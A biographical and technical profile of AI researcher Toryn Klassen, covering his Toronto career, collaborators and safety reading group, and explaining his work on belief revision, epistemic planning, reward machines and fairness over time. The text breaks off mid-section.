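# Toryn Klassen: career and research in artificial intelligence

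## Education, posts and collaborators

Toryn Qwyllyn Klassen is a computer scientist and postdoctoral fellow at the University of Toronto, where he works with Professor Sheila McIlraith. He is also affiliated with the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, and the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. He writes on his homepage that his research often combines logic, the modelling of beliefs and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Recently he has worked on AI safety, particularly on how to judge whether an agent treats people fairly over time and how to keep an agent from causing harm that its stated objective leaves out.

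In August 2025, the computer science bibliography DBLP listed 21 conference and workshop papers and two journal articles under *Toryn Q. Klassen*. All have co-authors, and McIlraith is one of them on every paper since 2015. Klassen is the sole author only of his doctoral thesis, so it is usually impossible to separate his contribution to a result from his colleagues'.

Klassen is currently a CIFAR AI Safety Postdoctoral Fellow, according to the Vector Institute's profile, *Toryn Klassen*. The federal government funds these fellowships through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. It gave CIFAR $27 million for a research program attached to the new Canadian AI Safety Institute, and the program put $2.4 million into 12 projects in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Ten of the projects received one-year "Catalyst" grants of $100,000, with support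 for up to two postdoctoral researchers, who become CIFAR AI Safety Postdoctoral Fellows (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). McIlraith won one of these grants for a project on AI agents that organizations allow to run with partial autonomy. The project aims to turn written guidance, such as a training manual, into formal rules that people can read and check an agent against.

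That grant probably funds Klassen's fellowship. Brooks does not name the fellows, but one grant allows two, and the Vector Institute gives the same title to Silviu Pitis, who also works with McIlraith. If so, the fellowship began in 2025 or later. A one-year grant from June 2025 would have run out around the middle of 2026, yet the Vector Institute's *Newsroom* page still listed Klassen under that title in September 2026. He may have started late, the funding may have lasted longer, or the page may be out of date.

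### Calgary and Toronto

Klassen earned two bachelor's degrees at the University of Calgary between 2008 and 2013. One was an honours degree in computer science with a concentration in algorithms and complexity theory, and the other was in applied mathematics with a minor in philosophy.

His first paper, from these years, is about hashing rather than AI. He published *Independence of Tabulation-Based Hash Classes* in 2012 with Philipp Woelfel, a computer scientist at Calgary. A hash function turns a key, such as a name, into a number that determines where in a table to store the entry. Tabulation hashing cuts the key into pieces, looks up each piece in a table of random numbers and combines the results. "Independence" measures how close such a scheme comes to true randomness. A class of hash functions is *k*-independent if a function drawn from it at random gives any *k* different keys values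 that are uniformly distributed and unrelated to one another, like *k* rolls of a fair die.

In July 2013 he was on the Calgary team at the world finals of the ACM International Collegiate Programming Contest in St. Petersburg. According to ICPC's *The 2013 World Champions*, 120 teams of three reached the finals, out of 29,826 contestants from 2,322 universities. IT Business reported that the best Canadian team, from the University of Toronto, finished 46th, so Calgary finished lower.

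Klassen moved to Toronto the same year. He did his master's degree there from 2013 to 2015 and his PhD from 2015 to 2021. McIlraith and Hector Levesque, a specialist in the logic of knowledge and belief, supervised both degrees. The three wrote about reasoning by agents with limited resources, what readers of fiction believe, and how an agent should revise its beliefs. Belief revision is also the subject of his thesis, *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes*. He then stayed with McIlraith as a postdoctoral fellow. In the fall of 2023 they taught an advanced course together, *CSC2542*, on what older logical methods might contribute to systems such as large language models.

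### McIlraith's group and Klassen's co-authors

McIlraith completed her PhD at Toronto in 1997 under Raymond Reiter, who did much to develop the situation calculus, the logic of action that Klassen later used. She spent six years as a research scientist at Stanford and joined the Toronto faculty in 2003. She is now an associate director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute and sits on the research council of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. According to her university biography, she studies sequential decision making, in which an agent chooses a series of actions and each choice affects what it can do later. Her group works on such problems using planning, reinforcement learning and formal reasoning about knowledge and belief, and lists AI safety among its interests.

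Most of Klassen's co-authors have been members of this group, and the University of Toronto's *Team* page lists their dates. Rodrigo Toro Icarte was a doctoral student there until 2022 and is now an assistant professor at the Catholic University in Santiago, Chile. Richard Valenzano was a postdoctoral fellow from 2015 to 2017. They introduced reward machines with Klassen and McIlraith in 2018. A reward machine is a finite state machine, a simple device with a few internal stages, that tracks an agent's progress on a task and determines which reward applies at each stage. Margarita Castro and Ethan Waldie joined them to study how an agent could learn such a machine from experience. McIlraith's CV lists a 2025 paper on "pushdown" reward machines that she and Klassen wrote with Varricchione, Alechina, Dastani and Logan.

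Maayan Shvo, who graduated in 2023, worked with Klassen on theory of mind, an agent's model of what other agents believe and want. They published on how such a model could help an agent explain itself, work out what someone else is trying to do, or correct a person's misunderstanding of a plan.

Klassen wrote the safety papers with a partly different set of collaborators. Parand Alizadeh Alamdari, a current member of the group, has written with him since 2021 on side effects, the undesirable changes an AI system makes while pursuing an objective that leaves something out. The two have also worked on fairness, at first with Elliot Creager. Christian Muise, who has a background in planning, completed his PhD with McIlraith in 2013 and now teaches at Queen's University. He coauthored two papers with Klassen, one on side effects and one on plans that take account of what agents know.

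Andrew Li, a doctoral candidate since 2021, works with Klassen on deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. Several of their papers are about agents that cannot observe everything relevant to their task. Li says his current research uses formal languages to study agents that follow instructions, and a 2025 preprint with Klassen, *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, is part of that work.

Klassen shares two honours with these colleagues. In 2023 Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues won the IJCAI-JAIR Best Paper Prize for *Reward Machines* (2020), which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2022. The prize goes each year to one outstanding paper from the journal's previous five years, and the judges consider significance and presentation, according to the University of Toronto Robotics Institute's article *Sheila McIlraith awarded 2023 IJCAI-JAIR Best Paper Prize*.

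The other, smaller honour is an AI Risk Analysis Award, which Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith received at a 2022 NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety for their work on side effects. McIlraith notes that the workshop gave several. They appear to be the awards that the organizers had advertised in *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, with $50,000 set aside for researchers who adequately explained how their work bears on existential risk from AI. Entrants had to engage with existing arguments for such risks or with strategies for reducing them, so the analysis is weak evidence of how large Klassen himself thinks the risk is.

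### The Toronto AI Safety Reading Group

Klassen and McIlraith organize the Toronto AI Safety Reading Group, an initiative of the Vector Institute, the computer science department and the Schwartz Reisman Institute. Anyone may attend. Klassen also runs the mailing list for announcing the sessions and other AI safety events.

The group's record of past meetings begins on February 26, 2021, when Klassen gave an overview of AI safety, partly based on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. The group had held 55 sessions by November 18, 2026, about half of them in 2023 and 2024. Klassen led three more. In January 2022 he presented his own work with McIlraith, Muise and Jarvis Xu on planning to avoid side effects. In February 2023 he covered counterfactual harm, which measures harm against what would otherwise have happened. That July he discussed MACHIAVELLI,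 a benchmark that measures how far agents trade ethical behaviour for reward.

The other presenters' early sessions tended to be theoretical, covering topics such as how a machine might learn a person's goals by cooperating with them, or what incentives a given design creates for an agent. From 2023 on, many sessions were about large language models, including attacks that defeat their safeguards, methods for tracing what happens inside them, and ways to make them "unlearn" material. Some talks dealt with policy. Alicia Demanuele spoke on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in September 2024, and Sören Mindermann presented the International AI Safety Report in 2025 and its next edition in 2026. At the November 2026 session, Jessica Bo argued for treating people's over-reliance on AI as a safety problem. These topics are not evidence of Klassen's opinions, since reading group organizers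 routinely schedule work they disagree with.

### Basic concepts in his research

Klassen's papers draw on two ways of getting an agent to act well, and one example can illustrate both. A robot is in a row of three rooms, A, B and C, and room C has a coffee machine.

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough to predict what any action will lead to. Here it is the room the robot is in. An *action* is something the robot can do, such as move left or right. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, for example "always move right". After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number the designer has chosen to reflect how well things are going. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every move and gains 10 for entering room C, where the task ends. The aim is to learn behaviour that "maximizes the expected cumulative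 reward", as Toro Icarte, Klassen and their co-authors put it in *Learning Reward Machines* (2023). At the start the robot doesn't know where its moves lead or what rewards they bring, so it has to try them.

The *value function* gives the total future reward that the agent can expect from a given state. For a policy π it is

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where s is the starting state, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow under π, and E stands for the average over whatever chance is involved. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Set γ at 0.9 and let the robot always move right. From room B it pays 1 and earns 10, so V(B) = 9. From room A it pays 1 and arrives in B, so V(A) = −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. The second sum reuses the answer to the first, and many learning methods depend on this: the robot can improve its estimate for one state from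 its estimate for the next, without finishing the whole route every time. Three rooms fit in a table. Camera images do not, which is why deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to estimate values or to choose actions.

In *symbolic planning*, someone describes the robot's actions beforehand, so the robot doesn't have to discover what they do. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. "Move from A to B" requires that the robot is in A, and its effect is that the robot is in B and no longer in A. "Take coffee" requires that the robot is in C, and its effect is that the robot holds the coffee. Given a starting point in A and the goal of being back in A with coffee, a planner searches through possible sequences of actions and returns one that works: right, right, take coffee, left, left. The robot needs no practice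 runs, and a person can check the plan before the robot moves. But the plan can fail if the description is incomplete, for example if the door to C is locked and the description leaves out doors. A learning robot would find out about the door by bumping into it, perhaps many times.

Planning of this kind is one use of *knowledge representation*, which Klassen and McIlraith define in their course description as the study of "symbolic representations of knowledge and associated mechanisms for automated reasoning". A program might store the fact that the robot holds the coffee and the rule that whatever the robot holds is in the same room as the robot. Once the robot is back in A, the program can conclude that the coffee is in A, though nobody entered that fact. The same methods can represent beliefs, including false ones. A colleague who did not see the robot pass may still believe that the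 coffee is in C, and a program helping her find it needs to record both where the coffee is and where she thinks it is.

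## Logic, beliefs and planning

### Belief with limited effort

A program that keeps track of what a colleague believes also needs to represent which conclusions she has drawn. The standard model of belief in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, comes from Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. It represents an agent's uncertainty as a set of possible worlds, the different ways the agent thinks reality might be, and the agent believes whatever is true in all of them. Anything that follows from those beliefs is also true in all of these worlds, so the agent believes that too, a property called logical omniscience. Under this model, for example, someone who knew the rules of chess would already know the best opening move.

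During his master's degree, Klassen worked on a logic that does not assume an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. In *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (2015), Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque sort an agent's beliefs into numbered levels according to the effort needed to reach them. Level 0 contains roughly what the agent can read off its stored facts. Each higher level allows one more nested step of reasoning by cases, in which the agent supposes that a statement is true, then that it is false, and accepts a conclusion that follows both times.

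Suppose an agent has stored the facts that Ann or Bob is in the office, and that the door is open if either of them is in. The door must be open, but at level 0 the agent doesn't believe it, because neither fact establishes who is in. At level 1 it can consider both cases. If Ann is in, the door is open, and if she isn't, Bob must be, so the door is open in that case too. The agent therefore believes that the door is open.

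Klassen and his co-authors proved that at every level an agent believes only what follows from its facts, and that if the set of facts is finite, the agent believes each consequence at some level. For a fixed level, a program can check in polynomial time whether the agent believes a statement, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This holds if each stored fact is a list of alternatives, such as "A and B, or else C". Rewriting a long fact in that form can take exponential time, so the method works best with a large collection of short facts.

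The logic does not determine how much effort a question deserves, leaving that to some other mechanism. Agents also cannot reason about their own beliefs, an ability Klassen and colleagues would have liked to add. People use this ability when they conclude that they have no older brother because it would be obvious to them if they did. An agent with contradictory beliefs will eventually believe everything, and it cannot recover by giving up a belief because new information can only add beliefs in this logic.

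### Plausibility levels

Klassen's doctoral thesis, *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes* (2021), is about agents that can retract their beliefs. It expands on two papers from the 2018 and 2020 KR conferences. Klassen writes that it also covers how an agent can know how to achieve its goals while processes in its environment run on their own.

The earlier of the two papers, *Specifying Plausibility Levels for Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2018), starts from a framework that Levesque published in 2011 with Shapiro, Pagnucco and Lespérance. In the situation calculus, a *situation* is a history consisting of a starting point and the actions performed since. The agent doesn't know which starting point is the real one, so it considers several. A situation is *accessible* if, for all the agent knows, it could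 be the current one.

Shapiro and his co-authors gave every situation a numbered plausibility level, with lower numbers more plausible. The agent believes what is true in all the accessible situations at the lowest level. When it observes something, the situations that conflict with the observation become inaccessible, and the others keep their levels. If the observation rules out every situation at the lowest level, the agent believes what is true at the next level up and may have to drop a belief.

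That left the question of where the numbers come from. Writing them in by hand is awkward, and the exact values hardly matter anyway. Klassen and his colleagues get them by counting. The person modelling the domain introduces *abnormality* predicates, which mark that something is out of the ordinary. The set of things a predicate is true of is its extension, and the level of a situation s is the total size of these extensions:

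level(s) = |Ab₁(s)| + |Ab₂(s)| + …

The modeller then connects the abnormalities to ordinary facts by stating what the agent knows. In one of the paper's examples, the agent knows that P is true unless there is one abnormality, and that Q is true unless there is another. P could stand for "the coffee machine works" and Q for "the door is unlocked". In reality, the machine is broken and the door is locked.

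At the start there are nine accessible combinations of the two facts and the two abnormalities. (An abnormality doesn't force the machine to be broken. It only removes the guarantee that it works.) The agent can sense the state of the machine, and then the state of the door:

| Abnormalities | Accessible at the start | After sensing the machine | After also sensing the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
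| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| The agent believes | machine works, door unlocked | machine broken, door unlocked | machine broken, door locked |

The first observation leaves three combinations. In the most plausible one, which has one abnormality, the machine is broken but the door is still unlocked. The agent therefore drops its belief about the machine and keeps the one about the door until it senses that the door is locked.

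In 2014, Schwering and Lakemeyer had proposed another way to obtain the numbers. The modeller lists conditional statements, such as "a bird most plausibly flies", and the logic derives the levels from the list. For the coffee machine and the door, this gives only two levels, one for situations in which both beliefs are true and one for all other situations. When the agent learns that the machine is broken, it rules out every situation at the first level and so gives up its belief about the door as well. This is known as the "drowning problem". With this method, an agent also cannot conclude that penguins have beaks, because penguins, which don't fly, are already exceptional birds.

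Schwering and Lakemeyer's method also yields at most one more level than there are conditionals, while counting does not limit the number of levels. Klassen and colleagues describe an agent that finds a conspiracy less plausible the more people it involves, for any number of people. Everyone is in fact a conspirator, but at each point the agent believes that the only conspirators are those already revealed to it.

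Counting treats all abnormalities as equally bad, so the paper also lets the modeller rank them. In another example, an agent expects a light to be on. It would be surprised to find the switch down and more surprised to find the bulb burnt out. When it senses that the light is off, it wrongly concludes that the switch is down. It flips the switch up, senses again, and then realizes that the bulb has burnt out.

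Counting abnormalities was an unusual choice. Circumscription, the traditional method of reasoning with abnormalities, treats one situation as more plausible than another only if its abnormalities are a proper subset of the other's. Klassen and his co-authors show why that would fail here. Suppose one situation has abnormality a, another has b, and a third has both a and c. The third is less plausible than the first, so the agent dismisses it. If an observation then rules out only the first, the third becomes one of the most plausible situations, because neither {b} nor {a, c} contains the other. This violates the AGM postulates, a widely used set of conditions for rational belief change. With counting, the third situation stays dismissed because it has two abnormalities and the second has only one. The drawback is that any two abnormalities of the same rank must be less plausible than any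 one, which the modeller may not always want.

In the last part of the paper, actions can change what is abnormal. This lets the agent reason about events it didn't witness. If it sees wet ground, for instance, it can believe that there was rain and not a flood. In another case, the agent knows that money was lying in the street. Since this is abnormal, it believes, without looking, that someone has already taken the money.

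### Beliefs about what actions do

The agents in these examples can be wrong about facts, but they know how their own actions work. The second paper, *Changing Beliefs about Domain Dynamics in the Situation Calculus* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2020), covers agents that can also be wrong about how their actions work.

In the situation calculus, a successor state axiom is a rule for how a changeable property depends on the last action and the situation before it. One such rule might be that an agent holds an object if it has just tried to pick it up or was already holding it. Klassen and his colleagues build possible exceptions into the rule and attach an abnormality to each. They also weight the abnormalities, so that one with weight 3 counts as three abnormalities.

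In their main example the agent tries to pick up a cup, and its sensor shows that it is holding nothing. The cheapest explanation is a one-time failure, with a weight of 2. That this particular object can never be picked up costs 3, and that slippery objects in general can't be picked up costs 4. The agent tries the cup again and fails, then tries a dish and fails. The total cost of each explanation changes as follows:

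| Explanation | Cup fails once | Cup fails twice | Dish fails too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each failure was a one-time event | **2** | 4 | 6 |
| Each object is an exception | 3 | **3** | 6 |
| The cup is an exception, the dish a one-time failure | – | – | 5 |
| Slippery objects can't be picked up | 4 | 4 | **4** |

After failing once to pick up the cup, the agent treats the failure as a fluke and still expects to succeed. After a second failure, it believes it can pick up anything except the cup. When it also fails to pick up the dish, it concludes that it cannot pick up slippery objects and assumes that the cup and the dish are both slippery, which adds no penalty.

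This last belief is false, because the agent in the example can't pick up any object. More failures wouldn't correct the belief, because the agent can't check whether an object is slippery and so can assume that each new one is.

The authors acknowledge that the modeller has to anticipate every kind of exception and decide how far the agent should generalize from it. They contrast this with inductive logic programming, which tries to learn general rules from examples. Their agent also changes its beliefs about actions only by observing the current state of the world. It can't be told how actions work, as a person can by reading a physics textbook. It always knows which actions have occurred, so it can't suppose that someone else took the cup.

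Klassen and colleagues also apply the simpler rules that an agent comes to believe to *regression*, which rewrites a question about the situation after several actions as a question about the situation before them. It does this by repeatedly replacing a property with the conditions its rule gives. Some rules make the question grow. If each step replaces each condition with two, ten actions turn one condition into 1,024. An agent that has come to believe the property never changes can use that rule instead, which keeps the question the same size. Klassen and colleagues prove that regressing with believed rules gives answers that agree with the agent's other beliefs. They leave open how the agent should choose the most efficient rules.

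### Actions with unexpected results

Claßen and Delgrande (2021), in *An Account of Intensional and Extensional Actions, and its Application to Belief*, cite both KR papers but treat failure differently. They divide the details of an action into those the agent controls and those "nature" determines. When an agent flips a coin, for example, it chooses the coin, and nature determines the result. Heads and tails both have plausibility 0, a failed flip has 1, and a coin that lands on its side has 2. The agent knows it flipped the coin, but not which of these versions of the action took place.

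Sensors can fail in the same way. Suppose an agent checks a light three times, its sensor reports "off", "on" and "on", and the agent believes whatever requires the fewest false reports. After the first report, it believes that the light is off. After the second, "on" and "off" each require one false report, so it believes neither. After the third, "on" requires one false report and "off" requires two, so the agent believes that the light is on and that the first report was wrong.

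In the KR papers, a sensor is normally right. Klassen and his colleagues point out that a modeller could still allow for a false positive by adding an abnormality that causes one, so the difference here is partly a matter of convenience.

Claßen and Delgrande also raise a more basic problem with earlier work. In many versions of the situation calculus, performing an action eliminates every situation in which the action was impossible. They give the example of a robot arm with an electromagnet that works only if the current is on. The robot doesn't know whether the current is on, but when it tries to pick up an iron object, it concludes without looking that the current is on and that it has lifted the object. The 2020 paper by Klassen and his co-authors also eliminates situations in this way. The paper's cup example avoids the problem because trying to pick something up is always possible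 there, even if it doesn't work. Claßen and Delgrande's solution is similar but applies to every action. If an action's preconditions don't hold, nothing happens.

They call their approach "significantly more general" than previous ones. This seems right for unreliable actions and sensors, but they leave lasting malfunctions to future work. The cup example concerns that kind of failure and when an agent should stop attributing it to bad luck.

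### Other agents' beliefs

In his work with Shvo, Klassen turned from single agents with beliefs about the world to multiple agents that also have beliefs about each other's beliefs.

Plan recognition is the task of working out someone's goal and plan from what they do. In *Epistemic Plan Recognition*, Shvo, Klassen and colleagues (2020) treat it as a use of theory of mind, since the observer has to attribute beliefs and goals to the person acting. Their version can also recognize goals about knowledge. For example, a man who opens one drawer after another and takes nothing out may want to find out where something is.

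In *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020) apply belief revision to explanations. They define an explanation in terms of what the agents believe and how the agents revise those beliefs, so an explanation that works for one listener may not work for another. An explanation can also refer to a belief, as when a robot explains that a colleague went to room C because she thought the coffee was there.

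That colleague's plan depends on a false belief, and someone who knows better could help. In *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2022) study cases in which agents disagree about whether a plan is *valid*, meaning that it will achieve its goal. Their method looks for a way to resolve the disagreement by communicating, acting, or both. If the colleague wrongly believes that the door to room C is unlocked, the robot could tell her that it is locked, or unlock it so that her belief becomes true.

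To find such solutions, Shvo and colleagues represent the agents' beliefs in an epistemic logic that allows nesting, such as "the robot believes that she believes the door is unlocked". They then give a classical planner, an ordinary symbolic program, the goal of removing the disagreement, according to the appendix to *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*. The method resolved disagreements in several test domains and, in a user study, misconceptions held by people. Shvo and colleagues conclude that it "shows promise for human decision support".

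In these tasks, a plan either achieves its goal or doesn't. In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith (2023) combine epistemic planning, where the goal is for agents to know or believe something, with planning that also tries to satisfy preferences. This workshop paper followed their KR 2023 paper on the same subject. A robot told to move the coffee must do so, but it could prefer a plan that leaves everyone knowing where the coffee is. A more general preference is for agents to have as many true beliefs as possible. The idea is closely related to Klassen's work on side effects, some of which are changes to what people know.

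### Goal regression and generalised planning

In 2025 Klassen returned to regression in work with Chen, Hofmann and McIlraith on MOOSE, a system for *generalised planning*. This means finding a single procedure that solves a family of related problems, so that a planner does not have to start again for each one.

Goal regression works backwards from an agent's goal. If a robot's goal is to hold the coffee and its last action is "take coffee", then it must be in room C just before that action. If the action before that is "move from B to C", it must have been in B. Repeating this step gives the conditions under which the plan will work and leaves out irrelevant details, such as the colour of the walls or what is in the other rooms. A planner can then reuse the plan wherever those conditions hold.

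## Rewards and fairness that depend on past events

Planners such as MOOSE start from a description of what each action does, but a reinforcement learning agent has only its rewards to guide it. This causes a problem when a task has stages. Suppose a robot should get coffee in room C and then deliver it to room A. Entering A should earn a reward only if the robot already has the coffee. The robot's location is the same either way, so a reward that depends only on location can't express the task.

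A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the resulting state, and *non-Markovian* if it also depends on earlier events. A designer could make the coffee reward Markovian by adding "has coffee" to the state, but would have to work out a new addition for every task. Reward machines are a general way to do this, and also give the agent information that helps it learn faster.

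### Reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues define two versions of a reward machine. The simpler one is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the starting state, and F is a set of terminal states that end the task. At each step a separate program, the *labelling function*, returns the set σ of events that have just occurred, such as "coffee" or "office". The machine then moves from its state u to δᵤ(u, σ) and outputs the reward δᵣ(u, σ).

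In their main example, an agent must deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any of the decorations in the building:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration broken | end | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | office | end | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration broken | end | 0 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

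The agent chooses its actions based on the pair (s, u), where s is its location and u is the machine state. Standing outside the office with coffee and standing there without it are now different states, so the reward is Markovian again and any standard learning algorithm can work with it.

The decorations matter here only because the designer listed them. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines in general don't help a designer who forgets to penalize some kind of damage.

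### Reusing experience

A standard algorithm may still learn slowly. If the agent enters the office before it finds any coffee, it learns only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee. But anyone who can read the machine also knows that the agent would have earned a reward of 1 and finished if it had been carrying coffee.

Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), an algorithm from the prize-winning 2020 paper, uses this information. After each real action a, which takes the agent from s to s′, CRM goes through every machine state ū and looks up what the machine would have done there. It then trains the agent on all the results:

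(s, ū), action a → reward δᵣ(ū, σ), next pair (s′, δᵤ(ū, σ)).

One step into the office therefore produces two experiences, one in which the agent has no coffee and gets a reward of 0, and one in which it has coffee and gets a reward of 1. The agent may already know the way to the office by the time it finds the coffee. The extra experiences are accurate because the machine state does not affect how the agent moves.

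CRM works with methods such as Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for taking each action in each state. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with CRM converges to an optimal policy if the estimates fit in a table and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Their earlier algorithm from 2018, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), uses the same basic idea but learns a separate set of estimates for each machine state. The two are equivalent when the estimates are stored in tables, but with neural networks QRM needs one network per machine state, while CRM needs only one, which takes the machine state as an input.

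In one experiment, a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. It earned 1,000 points per lap, minus a small penalty for using force. The baseline, a standard deep reinforcement learning method called DDPG, had access to the machine state but learned only from real experiences. It did no better than acting at random, even after 30 million steps. With CRM, the robot averaged 9 laps by the end of training.

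A third method, HRM, learns a separate policy for each transition in the machine, and it averaged about 6 laps. HRM trained the robot only to reach the next point quickly, so the robot arrived at full speed and overshot. With CRM, the robot learned to slow down before turning. HRM did better when the robot had to run in one direction to a distant point and earned its reward only at the end. With HRM, the robot got there in under 90 steps, while CRM needed 120 in some runs and was unreliable. CRM's use of imagined machine states helps little if those states rarely lead to a reward either.

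The extra experiences also take time to process. In a Minecraft-like grid with ten tasks, training took 1.3 minutes with plain Q-learning and 49 minutes with CRM. The extra computing time is worthwhile if acting in the world is slow or expensive, as it is for a physical robot.

Designers don't have to build a reward machine by hand. In 2019 Camacho, Klassen and colleagues showed how to translate tasks into reward machines from several formal languages, including linear temporal logic (LTL), which expresses statements about order in time.

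### Learning the machine and detecting events

Someone still has to know the task's structure in advance. In *Learning Reward Machines* and the 2019 conference paper it expands, the agent instead builds a reward machine from its own experience. The agent can't observe everything relevant, so it needs some record of the past. According to Klassen, the method uses discrete optimization to find a finite state machine that summarizes the agent's history, and the later version performs better because it uses local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a candidate solution. Wang, Klassen and colleagues (2023) approached partial observability differently, using full information available only during training to help an agent learn to represent its beliefs about the hidden state.

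These ways of learning a machine assume that the labelling function is always right. If a detector wrongly reports "coffee" even once, the machine moves to u₁ and stays there, so the agent heads for the office with nothing to deliver. If errors are independent and the false alarm rate is 1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is 63%.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), by Li, Klassen and colleagues, considers settings where the agent can't directly observe the true events. It proposes several algorithms that use the structure of the task despite this uncertainty, and it shows that naive approaches can fail. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) continues work on this problem, using machines with a separate rejecting state for failures that the agent can't undo.

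### Tasks that need a stack

Since a reward machine has a fixed number of states, it can't keep track of something that grows without limit. Suppose an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and then return by exactly the same path. It needs a record of every move, and for any given reward machine some paths will be too long to record.

In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) add a stack to reward machines. A stack is a memory in which the machine can put symbols on top and read or remove only the top one. On the way to the treasure, the machine adds a symbol for each move. On the way back, the agent has to do the opposite of the top symbol, which the machine then removes. If the agent went right, right and up, it must return by going down, left and left. The next state and the reward now depend on the machine's current state,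 the event and the top symbol.

With four directions and up to ten moves, the stack can have 1,398,101 different contents, and an agent that sees the whole stack in principle needs to learn what to do for each. In the maze, the top symbol is enough to determine the next move, which leaves only five cases, including the empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether the top *k* symbols are enough in a given task. The test requires first solving a version of the task with the full stack, so it is more useful for analysing small problems than for saving work on large ones.

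They compared their machines with counting reward automata, proposed by Bester and colleagues in 2024, which use counters instead of a stack. With two or more counters, these can express more tasks than a machine with one stack, but they have to record a path as a number that grows exponentially with the path's length. In mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 squares, the agent that saw only the top symbol of the stack learned the task every time. The agent that saw the full stack succeeded only in the smallest maze, as did one of the two agents with counters. The other counter agent never succeeded. The counter agents were at a particular disadvantage here because updating the counters took so long that episodes probably hit a time limit. On a task that Bester and colleagues had designed, the better counter agent did about as well as the agent that saw only the top of the stack.

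Looking only at the top of the stack can also be a mistake. In another test, an agent has to order soap for up to five paint stains, and each order of *i* units costs *i*/(*i* + 1). Ordering five units at once costs 0.83, compared with 2.5 for ordering them one at a time. The agent has to know how many stains are on the stack to order the right amount, and only the agent that could see all five symbols learned to order correctly.

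### Connecting symbols to perception

All these methods need a labelling function. In most experiments, a programmer writes it using the simulator's internal data, which a robot with a camera does not have. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) have the agent learn what the symbols mean from a fixed set of labelled recordings, by training a classifier to recognize each basic property, such as "red" or "triangle". A person can then write a new task as a reward machine, and the agent practises it by running the machine on its own classifications, without outside rewards.

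Since a robot acting at random may never pick up a box, the agent also needs some measure of progress. From the recordings it learns a value function for each property and its negation, which estimates how close it is to making that property true. It combines these estimates by a simple rule:

V(red and triangle) ≈ min(V(red), V(triangle)), V(red or triangle) ≈ max(V(red), V(triangle)).

The rule can be badly wrong. For example, the first estimate is high when a red circle and a blue triangle are nearby, even if there is no red triangle anywhere. But the agent uses these estimates only for *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards that don't change which policy is best. A bad estimate can therefore slow learning without changing the task.

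Li and colleagues tested the method in a grid with coloured shapes and on a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. For the grid, they recorded 5,000 sequences of random actions. For the arm, they recorded 350 sequences by controlling it themselves, never handling more than one box at a time. The agent still learned to pick up all three boxes in a given order. When the task was to hold up the red box for as long as possible, it averaged 1,538 points, about twice the score of the best recording. It was less reliable when it had to find and lift the green box, which could be in a closed drawer, averaging 0.61 out of 1.

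Three baselines learned to map whole tasks to rewards or actions, without breaking the tasks into symbols. They scored zero on every task with the arm, although two of them had been built with the test tasks in mind. Without reward shaping, the new method also scored zero on those tasks.

Errors in the classifiers are more serious than errors in the progress estimates, because they change what the agent is trying to achieve. Li and colleagues warn that an agent whose interpretation differs from the human's could behave in harmful ways. One baseline had a similar problem. Its policy for the arm scored highly on the rewards it predicted but close to zero on the true ones. A hand-written program supplied the labels in these experiments, and they were always correct, so the results don't show how well the method would handle human labelling mistakes.

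### Fairness over time

Fairness can depend on history, as the coffee reward does. Whether it is fair to give someone the next item depends on who received the earlier ones. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two countries that each receive 40,000 doses of vaccine over four months. If one country gets its whole share in the first two months, the totals are equal at the end, but people in the other country have spent two months without protection.

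A smaller case has the same structure. Two people, A and B, receive four items one at a time, in the order AABB or ABAB. Their totals are:

| After step | AABB | ABAB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 1, B 0 | A 1, B 0 |
| 2 | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |
| 3 | A 2, B 1 | A 2, B 1 |
| 4 | A 2, B 2 | A 2, B 2 |

Alamdari and colleagues distinguish four ways of assessing such a process:

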